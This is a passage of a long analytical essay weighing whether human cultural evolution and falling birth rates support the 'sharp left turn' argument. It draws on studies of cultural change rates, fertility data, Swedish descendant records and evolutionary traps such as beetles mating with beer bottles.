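Perreault had earlier compared the pace of culture and biology more directly. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts and 503 in the bodies of animals. Most of the artefacts were North American, and they included arrowheads, pots, longhouses and the stems of clay pipes. He measured both kinds of change in darwins, a unit that biologists use for fossils:

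rate in darwins = ln(later size ÷ earlier size) ÷ time in millions of years

For example, if arrowheads lengthen from 40 to 44 millimetres in a century, the rate is ln(1.1) ÷ 0.0001, or about 950 darwins. If fashion then changes and they are back to 40 millimetres a century later, someone with samples from all three dates finds two rapid changes of about 950 darwins each, while someone with only the first and last samples finds no change.

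Long intervals hide reversals in this way, so measured rates fall as the interval grows. In Perreault's data, lengthening the interval a thousandfold lowers the typical rate for artefacts about 63-fold. Archaeologists usually have more closely spaced samples from recent times, so recent change would look faster even if the true pace had never altered. Perreault thinks this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration of human technology. (Paige's longest sequences avoid the problem of reversals, because a record length can't shrink, but a larger number of sites still gives recent people more chances to set one.)

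Perreault therefore compared artefacts and animals over equal intervals.

| Interval | Typical rate for artefacts | Typical rate for animals | Artefacts are faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | about 76,000 darwins | about 76,000 darwins | no difference |
| One year | about 22,000 | about 14,700 | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 years | about 349 | about 61 | 5.7 times |

Over 1,000 years, a typical artefact dimension changes by 42 percent and a typical animal dimension by 6 percent. If Perreault's trend lines are extended to a million years, much longer than his artefacts cover, the gap grows to a factor of about 22. Perreault warns that he may have missed the fastest cultural changes because he included only places where the population seemed continuous. When objects change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the local people changed their habits or new people arrived.

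A later study found even less difference. Ben Lambert and colleagues (2020) tracked the musical content of pop songs, the topics of medical papers and nineteenth-century novels, and the body size of cars, and compared them with animals from long-term field studies. Inside Science reported that they changed at about the same speed as most of the animals. But these animals were evolving unusually fast. Biologists had chosen to study Darwin's finches and scarlet tiger moths hoping to see evolution within decades, and according to Scientific American, Lambert and colleagues treated their rates as close to the upper limit for living things.

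Researchers attribute the lack of long-term change in modern culture to "some constraining force", according to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*. Songs, for instance, vary a lot from year to year but drift back toward what listeners already like.

Neither study contradicts Pope's figure, because he estimated how fast people accumulate useful information, whereas the studies measured how fast things change form. A car from 2010 may be the same length as one from 1950 and still be far safer and use much less fuel. Perreault also used absolute rates, which count growth and shrinkage alike, so potters could double the thickness of their pots and then halve it again, scoring a high rate both times without learning anything.

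Measurements of form also tend to miss the largest gains in capability. Perreault compared arrowheads with earlier arrowheads, so his data would not show the replacement of spears by bows. Measuring capability would require something like how much food a person can obtain in an hour, or the range of climates in which a group can survive. Perreault doubts that his results extend to the performance of modern information technology. His work is good evidence that culture can outpace biological change over centuries, which few people doubted, but a factor of six in the dimensions of pots and arrowheads cannot be used to test the figure of 100,000.

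### A larger channel and its rivals

If capability did start to rise faster about 600,000 years ago, many other things were changing around the same time. During the Middle Pleistocene, from roughly 770,000 to 130,000 years ago, hominins evolved larger brains, began to use fire regularly and made tools from several parts.

Pope's explanation is that people became able to pass on more of what they learned. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* offers some support from hafting, which requires shaping a stone, preparing a handle and joining them, often with an adhesive that is difficult to make. A learner could hardly pick this up by watching, so experienced toolmakers probably demonstrated it on purpose. But archaeologists infer the teaching from the tools and have no separate evidence that teaching improved first. Somebody also had to invent hafting before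 anyone could teach it.

A commenter on Kulveit's post emphasises language instead, arguing that our ancestors lacked an efficient code more than they lacked capacity. A child can watch her uncle gather mushrooms for years without learning which kind killed her grandfather, because nobody picks that kind any more, but her uncle can tell her in one sentence. Language would also have made cooperation easier, since people could plan a hunt before they saw the animals.

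Pope could accept all this and count language as a larger channel, while Kulveit counts it as a separate discovery, which would make an abrupt rise more likely. The archaeological evidence can't show which view is right, because speech leaves no trace in the ground. Key links complex language to the tools of about 600,000 years ago, and notes that this is later than the anatomy suggests. But if we use those tools to date language, we can't also use them as evidence that language came first and caused them.

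Fire may also have mattered because cooking makes food easier to chew and digest, which can leave more energy for a large brain. But hominins' guts were already shrinking between 2 and 1.8 million years ago, a million years before the first confirmed fires, so cooking can't have started that change unless hominins used fire much earlier than that. Tools for cutting meat and pounding plants could have started it instead. Key describes a loop in which better foraging provides the energy for a larger brain, and a larger brain allows still better foraging.

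Fire also gave people somewhere to meet. Clark et al. (2022) describe how living sites gradually, though unevenly, came to centre on hearths, where people had more opportunities to learn from one another. Gathering there would have increased the share of learning that people passed on, so fire is partly a cause of Pope's larger channel and not purely a competing explanation.

Key describes a loop in which each cultural advance favoured genes for learning it, and those genes made the next advance possible. If that happened, it isn't useful to say that either the genetic or the cultural change came first, and it is harder to separate brains from culture as Pope does. Key thinks such loops may have begun well over two million years ago.

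### Culture as a second search

Kulveit suggests instead that the important event was the start of a second evolutionary process, in which culture began to search through practices as natural selection searches through genomes. In his account, this search used many human brains at once and lost nothing essential when one person died.

Families along a coast might smoke fish in slightly different ways, so that only some of the fish keeps through the winter. If neighbours copy whoever still has food in spring, then after several generations everyone could be smoking fish with the same wood for the same number of days, without anyone knowing why it works. This result would come from comparing many families over many years rather than from any individual's learning, so it depends on how many variants people try and how often they copy the successful ones.

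In Pope's account, a larger channel only preserves what individuals have learned, whereas the second search creates knowledge that nobody gained in a single lifetime. The speed of one brain matters less in this search, because each trial takes a winter however fast the fish-smokers think. Kulveit suggests that it could have found fire, symbolic communication, and specialisation and trade, each of which then gave people a large new advantage.

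Kulveit's example of the 128-bit spell shows how abrupt such a discovery could be, but people would almost certainly never find a string that long by guessing. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 strings of 128 bits, and 10,000 people each trying one every second for a million years would test only about 3 × 10^17. They could test every 30-bit string in little more than a day. A discovery that comes very late but does come must lie between these extremes, or people must reach it through smaller steps that are useful in themselves. Such steps would remove some of the abruptness that he wants the example to allow.

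He offers the spell only as a possibility, and the hand-axe's long persistence is compatible with both the spell and poor copying.

Kulveit also warns that modern people may be a bad guide to how the process began. He estimates that culture has influenced who survived and had children for roughly ten thousand generations. Children learn from adults far more readily than young chimpanzees do, but selection may have given them this ability after culture became valuable. He compares using the ability to explain how the process began with explaining the origin of chihuahuas by an unused reserve of loyalty in their ancestors. Chihuahuas are loyal, but breeders selected for much of that loyalty when people were already keeping dogs.

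The warning applies equally to language, large brains and a talent for cooperation, including the causes Kulveit finds plausible. If cumulative culture is 600,000 years old, there have been about 30,000 generations of such selection, three times his figure. Dated tools are unusually valuable evidence because they partly avoid this problem: later selection can't alter a hand-axe in the ground. But 56 toolmaking sequences spread over three million years are too few to show which change came first.

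### Farming, science and industry

A channel opens only once, so one that opened in the Middle Pleistocene would not by itself explain why human capability accelerated again with farming, science and industry. A commenter on Kulveit's post therefore considers the start of farming a better candidate for a sharp turn than the origin of our species, noting that early *Homo sapiens* had tools and food supplies much like those of other hominins.

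Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, six by the commenter's count. People in the Americas had by then been separated from those in Eurasia for thousands of years, so neither a new gene nor a single invention could have spread to all the first farmers shortly beforehand. These populations must already have shared the abilities farming requires, and the end of the last ice age gave many of them a warmer, steadier climate at about the same time. The commenter suspects that human brains had slowly reorganised over the previous 250,000 years with little change in size. Fossil skulls can't readily confirm this, but farming's independent origins suggest that any such change was largely complete before these populations separated.

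Pope's defenders can answer that a growing stock of knowledge speeds up its own growth. But in the simple stock model, this feedback eventually gives a constant doubling time, so it can't explain why doublings came faster. Another comment on Kulveit's post adds population to the explanation, since more people make more discoveries and better technology feeds more people.

Suppose the percentage growth rate of knowledge is proportional to population, and population is proportional to knowledge. Each doubling of knowledge then takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling began 600,000 years ago and took 300,000 years, the fifth would end about 19,000 years ago and the tenth about 600 years ago. A graph of knowledge over time would look almost flat and then rise steeply, even though the rule never changed and no new factor appeared.

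This answers the objection fairly well, because it allows one early change to produce a slow start and a very fast finish. It would also explain how culture could accumulate for half a million years before its effects became dramatic. But it attributes the acceleration to the number of people and their use of earlier discoveries, rather than to fast brains. If people learned twice as fast, every interval in the example might be half as long, but the curve would have the same shape. The link between population and innovation in prehistory is also disputed, and technology's effect on population growth has weakened since birth rates fell.

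The historical accelerations also involved different processes. Writing greatly improved retention, since a clay tablet can outlast everyone who understood its contents. This fits Pope's emphasis on the channel, though it means the channel widened repeatedly. Science changed how people search, by making them test ideas and publish the results. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes an old count of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, which began to rise at the start of the scientific revolution. It also cautions that more contributions don't prove technology became more complex.

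Industry drew on the energy in coal, which plants had captured hundreds of millions of years before anyone learned to burn it in an engine. Learning played no part in creating that store of energy. Kulveit asks Pope whether the energy stored in wood would count as a "resource overhang", and the same question applies to coal on a larger scale. People needed accumulated knowledge to mine coal and build engines, so retaining knowledge was necessary. But if the overhang includes coal, it is not only capability that animals lost because their learning died with them.

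## Population records and the claim that humans broke from fitness

Farming and industry also helped the human population grow from a few million when farming began to more than eight billion now, which seems to count against the claim that humans broke from fitness. Yet most people now live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population steady, and few of them seem troubled that they are passing on fewer of their genes. Both sides have evidence because one looks at population growth and the other at current birth rates and motives.

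Suppose a couple raises two children in a city where the average couple raises three to adulthood and the population has just reached a record. The city is thriving if success is measured by the number of humans alive. Its average number of surviving children is high enough for the population to grow by half in a generation. The couple is still falling behind in relative reproduction, because they raise two-thirds as many children as their neighbours, and their genes will become rarer. They were not consciously aiming at fitness either, since they chose to have two children because they have a small flat and like to travel.

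Natural selection responds only to reproduction relative to others. The geneticist George Price put this into an equation. Its simplest form, for a trait that children inherit exactly, is:

change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with number of offspring ÷ average number of offspring

The covariance measures how much the trait and the number of offspring rise and fall together. If every animal had twice as many offspring, both the covariance and the average number of offspring would double, and the trait would change by the same amount.

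Suppose half the couples in a population carry some gene variant. These couples raise three children each and the others raise two, so carriers make up 60 percent of the next generation and the population grows by a quarter. Now suppose hard times halve both figures. Carriers still make up 60 percent of the next generation, but the population shrinks by more than a third. A gene can therefore spread through a population that is dying out. A whole species also can't do badly at relative reproduction, because its average member always does as well as the average, so we can only ask whether individuals reproduce as much as they could.

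### Growth before birth rates fell

The 2024 figure in this table comes from the United Nations (2024), and the others are conventional round estimates. Estimates for the start of farming range from about one million to ten million. The last column gives the number of surviving children per couple that would produce the growth since the row above, assuming 25-year generations.

| Date | People alive | Surviving children per couple |
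|---|---|---|
| 12,000 years ago | 5 million | |
| 2,000 years ago | 250 million | 2.02 |
| 1800 | 1 billion | 2.04 |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 8.2 billion | 3.0 |

(Longer lives also add to a population without any extra births, so the last two figures are somewhat too high.)

The human population must have been growing well before farming. By the time it began, people had spread from Africa to Australia, the Arctic and the Americas, and they could not have lived in many of these places without knowledge of clothing, boats and local food passed down from earlier generations. Nobody can say how fast the population grew, but it clearly grew alongside cumulative culture for tens of thousands of years.

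People probably could have had fewer children during much of this time. Jacob Cannell notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that forerunners of the condom are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. Either few people used such methods, or people used them too little to stop population growth.

The growth was extremely slow by modern standards, though. Women may have had five or more children, but over the long run an average of barely more than two per woman lived to become parents. Populations rose quickly in good centuries, but famines or plagues wiped out the gains.

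### Fewer births and greater wealth

Births began to fall in most of Europe in the second half of the nineteenth century. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, describes two stages of the decline. Until about 1970, the typical number of children per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three. Women then began to postpone their first child, from the age of 25 or earlier to around 30 in countries such as Germany and Spain, and many populations fell below two children per woman. The decline puzzles biologists because living standards rose throughout, and animals usually have more young when they have more to eat.

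Fertility fell later in the rest of the world. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* puts the world average at around five births per woman in 1950, and Dawn's *Pakistan's fertility rate has declined, says UN* gives 4.8 for 1970. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the latest edition, puts the average at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to 68 percent of the world's people, were below 2.1 births per woman that year. That is the usual figure for a stable population.

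The world needs slightly more than that. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put replacement at about 2.20, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls differ between countries. At 2.25 births per woman, each generation would be about 2 percent larger than the last, which is the average growth per generation over the eighteen centuries before 1800.

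In 2024, the average number of surviving children per woman worldwide was close to what it had been for most of history, but for a different reason. A farmer's wife in 1700 might have had five children and lost three, whereas a woman today has two and stops, although she could probably feed five.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think world fertility may already have fallen below replacement. The United Nations expects 2.23 births per woman in 2026, but they argue that this figure misses recent declines in countries such as Egypt and Mexico, and they calculate 2.19 at most. They acknowledge that the difference between 2.19 and the replacement rate of 2.20 is well within measurement error. They expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, whereas the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

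Some countries are far below replacement fertility. Thailand had 0.87 births per woman in 2025 and Colombia had 1.01. If Thailand stayed at that level, each generation would be about two-fifths the size of the one before, ignoring migration.

A world average can't show whether people with more resources have more children than their neighbours. Liu and Lummaa (2013) trace much of the interest in this question to a 1986 challenge by Daniel Vining, who observed that high-status families in societies with low or falling birth rates did not have more children despite their greater resources. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that people act to maximize their fitness than a falling average is, which might only mean that raising children has become difficult for everyone.

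### Whether small families pay off later

Having a small family does not necessarily reduce a parent's genetic fitness. Albatrosses lay one egg at a time, and parents who divide a small farm among nine children may end up with fewer grandchildren than parents who divide it among three. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa found evidence of it in three generations of Finnish families from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when the law required parish clergy to record births and deaths (*When fecundity does not equal fitness*, 2008).

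Many evolutionary demographers have extended this reasoning to modern families, according to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. Parents with two children can pay for a long education, and the children may pass their advantages on. If wealth eventually leads to more descendants, the small family would end up with more of them than a large one. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* points out that early studies of the idea were mostly theoretical because few researchers had records long enough to test it.

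In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to find all their biological descendants born by the end of 2009, and could follow 96 percent of the original group. The registers also included school marks, university attendance, income, marriages and deaths, and they used old hospital and census files for information about the original group's parents.

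Growing up in a small family helped people get ahead. After allowing for the parents' social position, children with at most one sibling had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than children with six or more siblings. That is roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 37th among a hundred pupils. They also earned more and were much more likely to go to university. The advantage was largest in well-off families.

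The link between family size and descendants' education lasted for generations, but it weakened. The size of the original family accounted for 2.0 percent of the variation in education among the children, 1.1 percent among the grandchildren and 0.3 percent among the great-grandchildren.

Keeping families small did not lead to more descendants. Beyond the first generation, people whose forebears had done so were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and they had no more children. In the original group, people of high social position had slightly more children, mainly because men from poorer families were more often childless, so Vining's pattern doesn't hold everywhere. By the great-grandchildren's generation this had reversed, partly because the better-off lines had children later, so fewer had been born by 2009.

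To avoid penalising families that were merely slower to reproduce, Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness. For each living descendant, they multiplied the number of children the descendant could still expect to have by the share of genes inherited from the original person. That share is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild. They then added up the results.

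For example, a woman born in 1920 might have children who are all past childbearing, four grandchildren who can each expect an average of 0.5 more children, and six great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. The grandchildren contribute 4 × ½ × ¼ = 0.5 and the great-grandchildren contribute 6 × 1.8 × ⅛ = 1.35, so her score is 1.85.

This score rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children, across the whole range and for people from both richer and poorer families. If having a small family increased long-term fitness, the score should have peaked at a moderate number of children. A person with six children had about three times the expected long-term fitness of a person with two. People in the original group had 1.7 children on average.

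The study covers people born at one hospital, in a country with a strong welfare state and no war or famine over the period. Wealth might save the descendants of small families in a disaster, but these records cannot test that because they contain no disaster. Goodman and colleagues also count only direct descendants, although fitness includes copies of a person's genes carried by other relatives. An aunt who pays for her nephew's degree may help him in life, but their results give little reason to think he will have many more children because of it. Despite these limits, the results are good evidence that modern parents in a rich country have far fewer children than would maximize their fitness.

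### A species with eight billion members

Cannell nonetheless calls the human species an enormous genetic success, judging by the number of humans alive. *Evolution Solved Alignment* gives an ordinary great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score above 10,000. His arithmetic is right, because 8.2 billion humans divided by 10,000 is 820,000, which is more than the number of living chimpanzees or gorillas.

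Cannell thinks a real failure would look like extinction, with a species becoming so intelligent that it stopped reproducing. If that happened often, archaeologists might have found the ruins of dinosaur cities, and they haven't. This is weak evidence, because as far as anyone knows only one species has ever become that intelligent. Cannell also concedes that people could ask the question only on a planet where their own species had survived.

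His critics answer that selection doesn't favour large populations as such. A commenter called TekhneMakre imagines a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, though each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. The gene would spread through the whole species even if the species then died out. Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups, so groups with such genes tend to lose out to others. TekhneMakre accepts this but argues that nearly all the selection that shaped humans happened within species. Price's equation supports TekhneMakre, though a population of eight billion isn't a failure by any ordinary standard.

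The two continued their discussion in a published dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Much of their disagreement was about what counts as an individual's failure. Cannell sees childless people as unremarkable, because in many species most animals never reproduce. He adds that dying young and choosing to have no children are equivalent as far as selection is concerned. TekhneMakre thinks the difference matters a great deal, because a choice is evidence of what the person wants. A seal pup eaten by a shark and a man who has a vasectomy may leave equally few descendants, but only the man could easily have left more.

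TekhneMakre also argues that people developed technology for their own reasons, that technology made them powerful, and that the extra copies of their DNA are a temporary by-product. Cannell objects that calling the copies "temporary" assumes the failure it is supposed to prove, and that only events that have already happened count as evidence. His objection seems right about forecasts of extinction. But even if the population peaked at nine billion and then went through a long decline, humans would far outnumber any other ape for a very long time, so population size is unlikely to settle the matter soon.

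In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace defends a broader version of Cannell's view. She suggests that natural selection, in its widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, rocks, tools and ideas. Although people don't have fifty children each, she thinks humanity has a fair chance of lasting extremely long and spreading to other galaxies. She finds it surprising that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago might lead to that future, and allows that people may still wreck their chances.

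Of the four measures listed, the number of humans alive is the closest to Grace's, but it is not the same. Population records can't test her measure, since most of the success she has in mind lies in the future. One reply to her post points out that surviving and gaining resources would help with almost any goal, so people could want both without caring about anything selection had favoured. Another suggests that calling humanity as a whole aligned with natural selection is rather empty, because an evolving population is natural selection at work.

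### What people aim at

Soares relies on what people try to do. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he says he would eagerly agree to be killed so that something else could use his atoms if this would fulfil his own values as fully as possible, but not if it would spread his genes. He also considers the objection that people love children and many very much want to have them, which might seem close enough to fitness.

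However, when the United Nations Population Fund surveyed 14,000 people in rich and poor countries, most considered two or three children ideal, according to Gulf News. Many had fewer than they wanted, for reasons such as money, housing and the lack of a suitable partner. Removing these obstacles would raise birth rates, but people would still have far fewer children than the number that would maximize fitness in the Swedish records. This is stronger evidence for Soares's claim than a thought experiment about atoms, because people's reactions to strange offers are hard to interpret.

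Cannell points out that some people come close to pursuing fitness. Some men go to great lengths to father children by donating sperm, a few by criminal means, and old noble families cared intensely about their bloodlines. TekhneMakre accepts some of these cases but thinks they are very rare. If most men wanted above all to spread their genes, sperm banks would presumably charge donors instead of paying them.

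Cannell's more important point is that conscious pursuit of fitness would probably be a poor design. A brain running on 20 watts can't calculate the genetic consequences of every meal and quarrel, so even a brain that selection had shaped perfectly would rely on simpler wants that usually lead to descendants. The fact that humans don't consciously aim at fitness therefore doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. It also doesn't show that humans broke from an earlier aim, since no ape could have aimed at inclusive fitness and biologists had no such concept until 1964.

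In a 2023 post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala questions whether fitness was ever a goal. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* lists the post among the main contributions to the debate. Taken literally, the title means that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait but is not itself what selection favors. Selection kept traits such as hunger, desire and tenderness toward infants because they had led to more descendants, and people still have these traits. On this view, one can ask whether hunger still leads to descendants, but it would be a mistake to accuse hungry people of abandoning the purpose for which evolution made them.

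TekhneMakre reached a similar conclusion in the dialogue with Cannell, after beginning by calling humans misaligned with evolution. That description makes little sense, TekhneMakre decided, because evolution doesn't plan and has no preferences about the distant future. TekhneMakre calls the relationship that remains "selection-misalignment", meaning that a process selects very strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. This is a better statement of Soares's claim because it doesn't require evolution to want anything. But it describes people 50,000 years ago just as well as people today, so it can't by itself explain why birth rates fell when they did.

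### A break that began with falling birth rates

The records do support a narrower break, in that people in modern societies have fewer children than they could raise. Goodman and colleagues note that richer men had more children in a range of pre-industrial societies. Some evidence, which other researchers dispute, suggests that family sizes in those societies were near the best for long-term fitness. In modern societies, the link between wealth and number of children has weakened or reversed, and people who could afford more children stop at two.

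This began in most of Europe in the second half of the nineteenth century and spread to most other countries after about 1970. It can happen while a population is growing. Europe's population kept rising after people began limiting the size of their families, because more of their children survived, and the world's population is still growing.

The break has therefore lasted about six generations in most of Europe, a little over 1 percent of the time since people began to farm. It has lasted longer in France, where births began to fall in the late eighteenth century. If Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture is right, people had been passing on and improving what they learned for some 600,000 years before birth rates fell anywhere.

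## Whether the speed ratio explains the break from fitness

Anyone who explains the break from fitness by the speed of learning also has to explain why the break came so late, because brains were already learning far faster than natural selection works when culture began to accumulate.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* lists three conditions for a repeat of what happened to humans, and speed is only one of them. The other two are that the brain's learning signals don't measure fitness and that selection can't intervene during a life. He means the list to cover the break from fitness as well as the rise in capability.

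Each condition explains something different. Suppose a young fisherman finds that he loves sailing alone, and by fifty he is the best sailor on the coast and has no children. The brain's signals explain how he could come to love something that leaves him with fewer descendants, since he can enjoy sailing whether or not he has children. The lack of intervention explains why he could carry on for thirty years. Selection doesn't correct him during his life, and any genes that made him fond of solitude become slightly rarer only because he dies childless. The speed of learning explains why he sailed well after a few summers, but not why he took up sailing, since the same billion updates could have made him just as good at courtship.

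Speed therefore affects how far behaviour can move before selection corrects it, but not the direction in which it moves.

Pope's earlier account of the break hardly uses speed. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he objects to treating the Stone Age as humanity's training and modern life as the test. Everyone starts learning afresh at birth, so he compares a forager and an office worker to two copies of one system that learned from different data. He expects such copies to differ more from each other than a single trained system would differ between two settings. For example, children 50,000 years ago had the same taste for sweetness as children today, but they couldn't learn to want ice cream because they had none.

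Pope returns to these different data in his exchange with Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. There, he uses them and the two-level arrangement to predict that modern people will behave differently from their ancestors, and he uses the billionfold disparity only to predict faster progress. So although he lists the speed ratio, he explains the break mostly by learning signals and surroundings.

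### A high ratio without a break

The speed ratio has probably changed little since our species appeared, because we have no reason to think that Stone Age brains learned at a very different rate or that generations were much longer or shorter. If a high ratio were enough to cause a break, people should already have had too few children 50,000 years ago, yet the population kept growing.

Bighorn sheep also have a high ratio, and what their herds seem to pass on has helped them eat better, which presumably helps them raise lambs.

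Pope could reply that a constant cause can have a delayed effect. Perhaps birth rates could fall only after learning had accumulated for a very long time and given people schools, cities and reliable contraceptives. That seems right, but then the break depends on what people had learned, and people with the same brains had also learned to make vaccines, sewers and better ploughs, which helped more children survive.

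The timing within Europe is also hard to explain by the speed ratio. French births began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before English births did, although England industrialised first. People in both countries learned at the same speed, and selection was equally slow in both, so something else must account for the difference.

### Beetles on beer bottles

Fast learning isn't necessary for a break from fitness either. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, described male Australian beetles trying to mate with short brown beer bottles. They suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to the way light reflected from its small bumps, which resembled the pitted surface of a beetle.

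They also ran a small test, described in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). They placed four bottles side by side on open ground, where passing males could see them. Two had attracted beetles within half an hour. In total, six males mounted the bottles, and all six stayed until the researchers removed them. The researchers found another male still holding on to its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

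The experiment was very small, with four bottles and six beetles, and nobody counted how many offspring the males lost. But a male can't fertilise eggs on a bottle, and he reached it without help from the accumulated learning of earlier beetles. His ancestors left descendants by approaching things with a certain colour and shine, because in their surroundings those things were female beetles.

Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes how animals keep relying on cues that used to lead to good outcomes after a sudden change has broken the connection. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* explains many such mistakes as errors of classification. An animal treats a new object as the familiar thing it most resembles. This usually works, but it also leads seabirds and turtles to eat plastic that has the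 colour, shape or movement of their prey.

Some aquatic insects lay their eggs on asphalt, which polarises light much as water does. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* extends the idea to a parasitic worm that changes the behaviour of its host. The worm may fall into a trap because its host responds to a misleading cue, even though the worm doesn't make the mistaken choice itself.

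Computer models show more clearly than field observations that a break from fitness doesn't require learning, because modellers can leave learning out. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson, 2012) simulated migratory birds choosing between two kinds of habitat. The birds inherited their preferences from their parents with small random changes, and did not learn. For the first 20 years, they tended to prefer the better habitat, where their numbers could grow by about 7 percent a year, over the other, where they could grow by about 2 percent.

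Each run then introduced one of two traps. In some runs, the best habitat deteriorated until birds there could no longer replace themselves, but it looked the same as before. In others, the good habitat stayed good, but useless land came to resemble it. In both cases, birds following a preference that had served their ancestors well now left fewer young. Populations were more likely to die out when their old habitat deteriorated than when useless land came to resemble it. Many could still survive because their preferences evolved quickly enough.

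These birds make no learning updates, so their speed ratio is zero, yet they still come to behave in ways that lower their fitness. The trap requires only an inherited preference and surroundings that change faster than selection can respond.

People made the bottles, the plastic and the roads, so rapid human learning is still behind the beetles' trouble, as it is behind most of the traps that biologists study. These include the traps in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005), where people bring in a plant or predator that the local animals misjudge. But a species that drifted to an island on a log could cause the same kind of mistake, and so could a sudden change in climate. The trapped animals' own speed of learning plays no part in any of these cases.

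Researchers usually call the same problem "mismatch" when it affects people. *Evolution of the polycrisis* argues that using separate terms may have kept scientists from asking which cues hold people in such situations. Its human examples include eating too much sugar where sugar is plentiful. Contraception also fits the pattern. *The evolution of personality disorders* notes that it separates mating success from reproduction, so desire can continue to guide behaviour even when it no longer leads to reproduction. An important difference from the beetles is that people made both the bottles and the contraceptives.

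### Old drives in a remade world

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who reviews the debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, centres his own explanation on this difference. He imagines a designer, Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn, along with innate drives such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She adjusted these drives until her humans did well in the Africa of that time, then left them alone until 2025.

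When she returns, people still have all the drives she installed, but they act on them in ways she never expected. They eat ice cream and explore imaginary landscapes in video games. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. They have also begun to alter her design where it doesn't suit them, using drugs that reduce hunger, sharpen attention or prevent pregnancy.

Ev never made people want fitness itself. This mattered little in ancient Africa, where people's drives led them to have enough children anyway. It mattered more as people gained the power to change their surroundings, because each change could weaken the connection between satisfying a drive and leaving descendants.

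Byrnes says a few animals also change their own environment, for instance by digging holes that alter the soil over many generations, but humans have changed theirs faster and more strangely than any other animal. He thinks Pope focuses on how people pass on ideas and leaves out how they judge those ideas and build on the better ones. As long as people keep doing this, their surroundings will keep changing, and Byrnes expects Ev would be even more surprised if she returned after another 100,000 years. The human break would then be a continuing process rather than a single release of stored-up potential.

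The speed of selection plays only a small part in the break from fitness. Byrnes assumes that 5,000 generations are too few for the design to evolve much, which in effect sets that speed to zero. Behaviour could still have either stayed in line with fitness or departed from it, as it did on the two imaginary islands whose people learned equally fast but wanted different things.

Byrnes's account also suggests a direction for the break from fitness, which the speed ratio can't do. He thinks cultures tend over time to produce things that satisfy innate drives more strongly and directly than anything before them. His examples include social media, fentanyl, and raising puppies. Raising puppies may draw on feelings that once served mainly to keep babies alive. He adds that people don't simply pursue whatever would stimulate them most. He doesn't want to take cocaine, for example, and he thinks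 people's most cherished values come from social instincts that technology can't yet satisfy very effectively.

This explains ice cream well but small families less completely. Tenderness toward infants is also an innate drive, and safer births and plentiful food made it easier to satisfy. Yet many parents stopped at two children, well short of the number they could have supported. The drives alone also don't explain why French couples stopped sooner than English ones, since both had the same drives. But if social instincts include a wish for approval, behavior depends heavily on what other people approve of, which can differ between countries.

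### Learning from teachers instead of parents

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Boyd and Richerson described how people could come to approve of having fewer children. A person's genes come only from their two parents, so a gene that leads its carriers to have fewer surviving children tends to become rarer. An ambition or an opinion can also come from a teacher, a priest, an employer or a friend, so it can spread even if the people who hold it have few children, as long as enough other people's children learn it from them.

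In a hypothetical town, half the couples want a small family and raise two children, while the other half want a large one and raise three. If every child copied its parents, only 40 percent of the next generation would want small families. But people with fewer children have more time to study, and they hold 70 percent of the teaching posts. If every child copied a teacher instead, 70 percent would want small families.

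If a third of the children copy their teachers and the rest copy their parents, the town stays evenly divided. If more than a third copy their teachers, small families become more popular, even though couples who have them raise fewer children. The result depends on who learns from whom and who gets to teach, not on the speed of anyone's brain.

This account could explain the timing of the break better than the speed ratio can. Throughout prehistory, children presumably learned mostly from relatives and a few neighbours. Schools, newspapers and jobs away from home greatly increased the influence of non-relatives.

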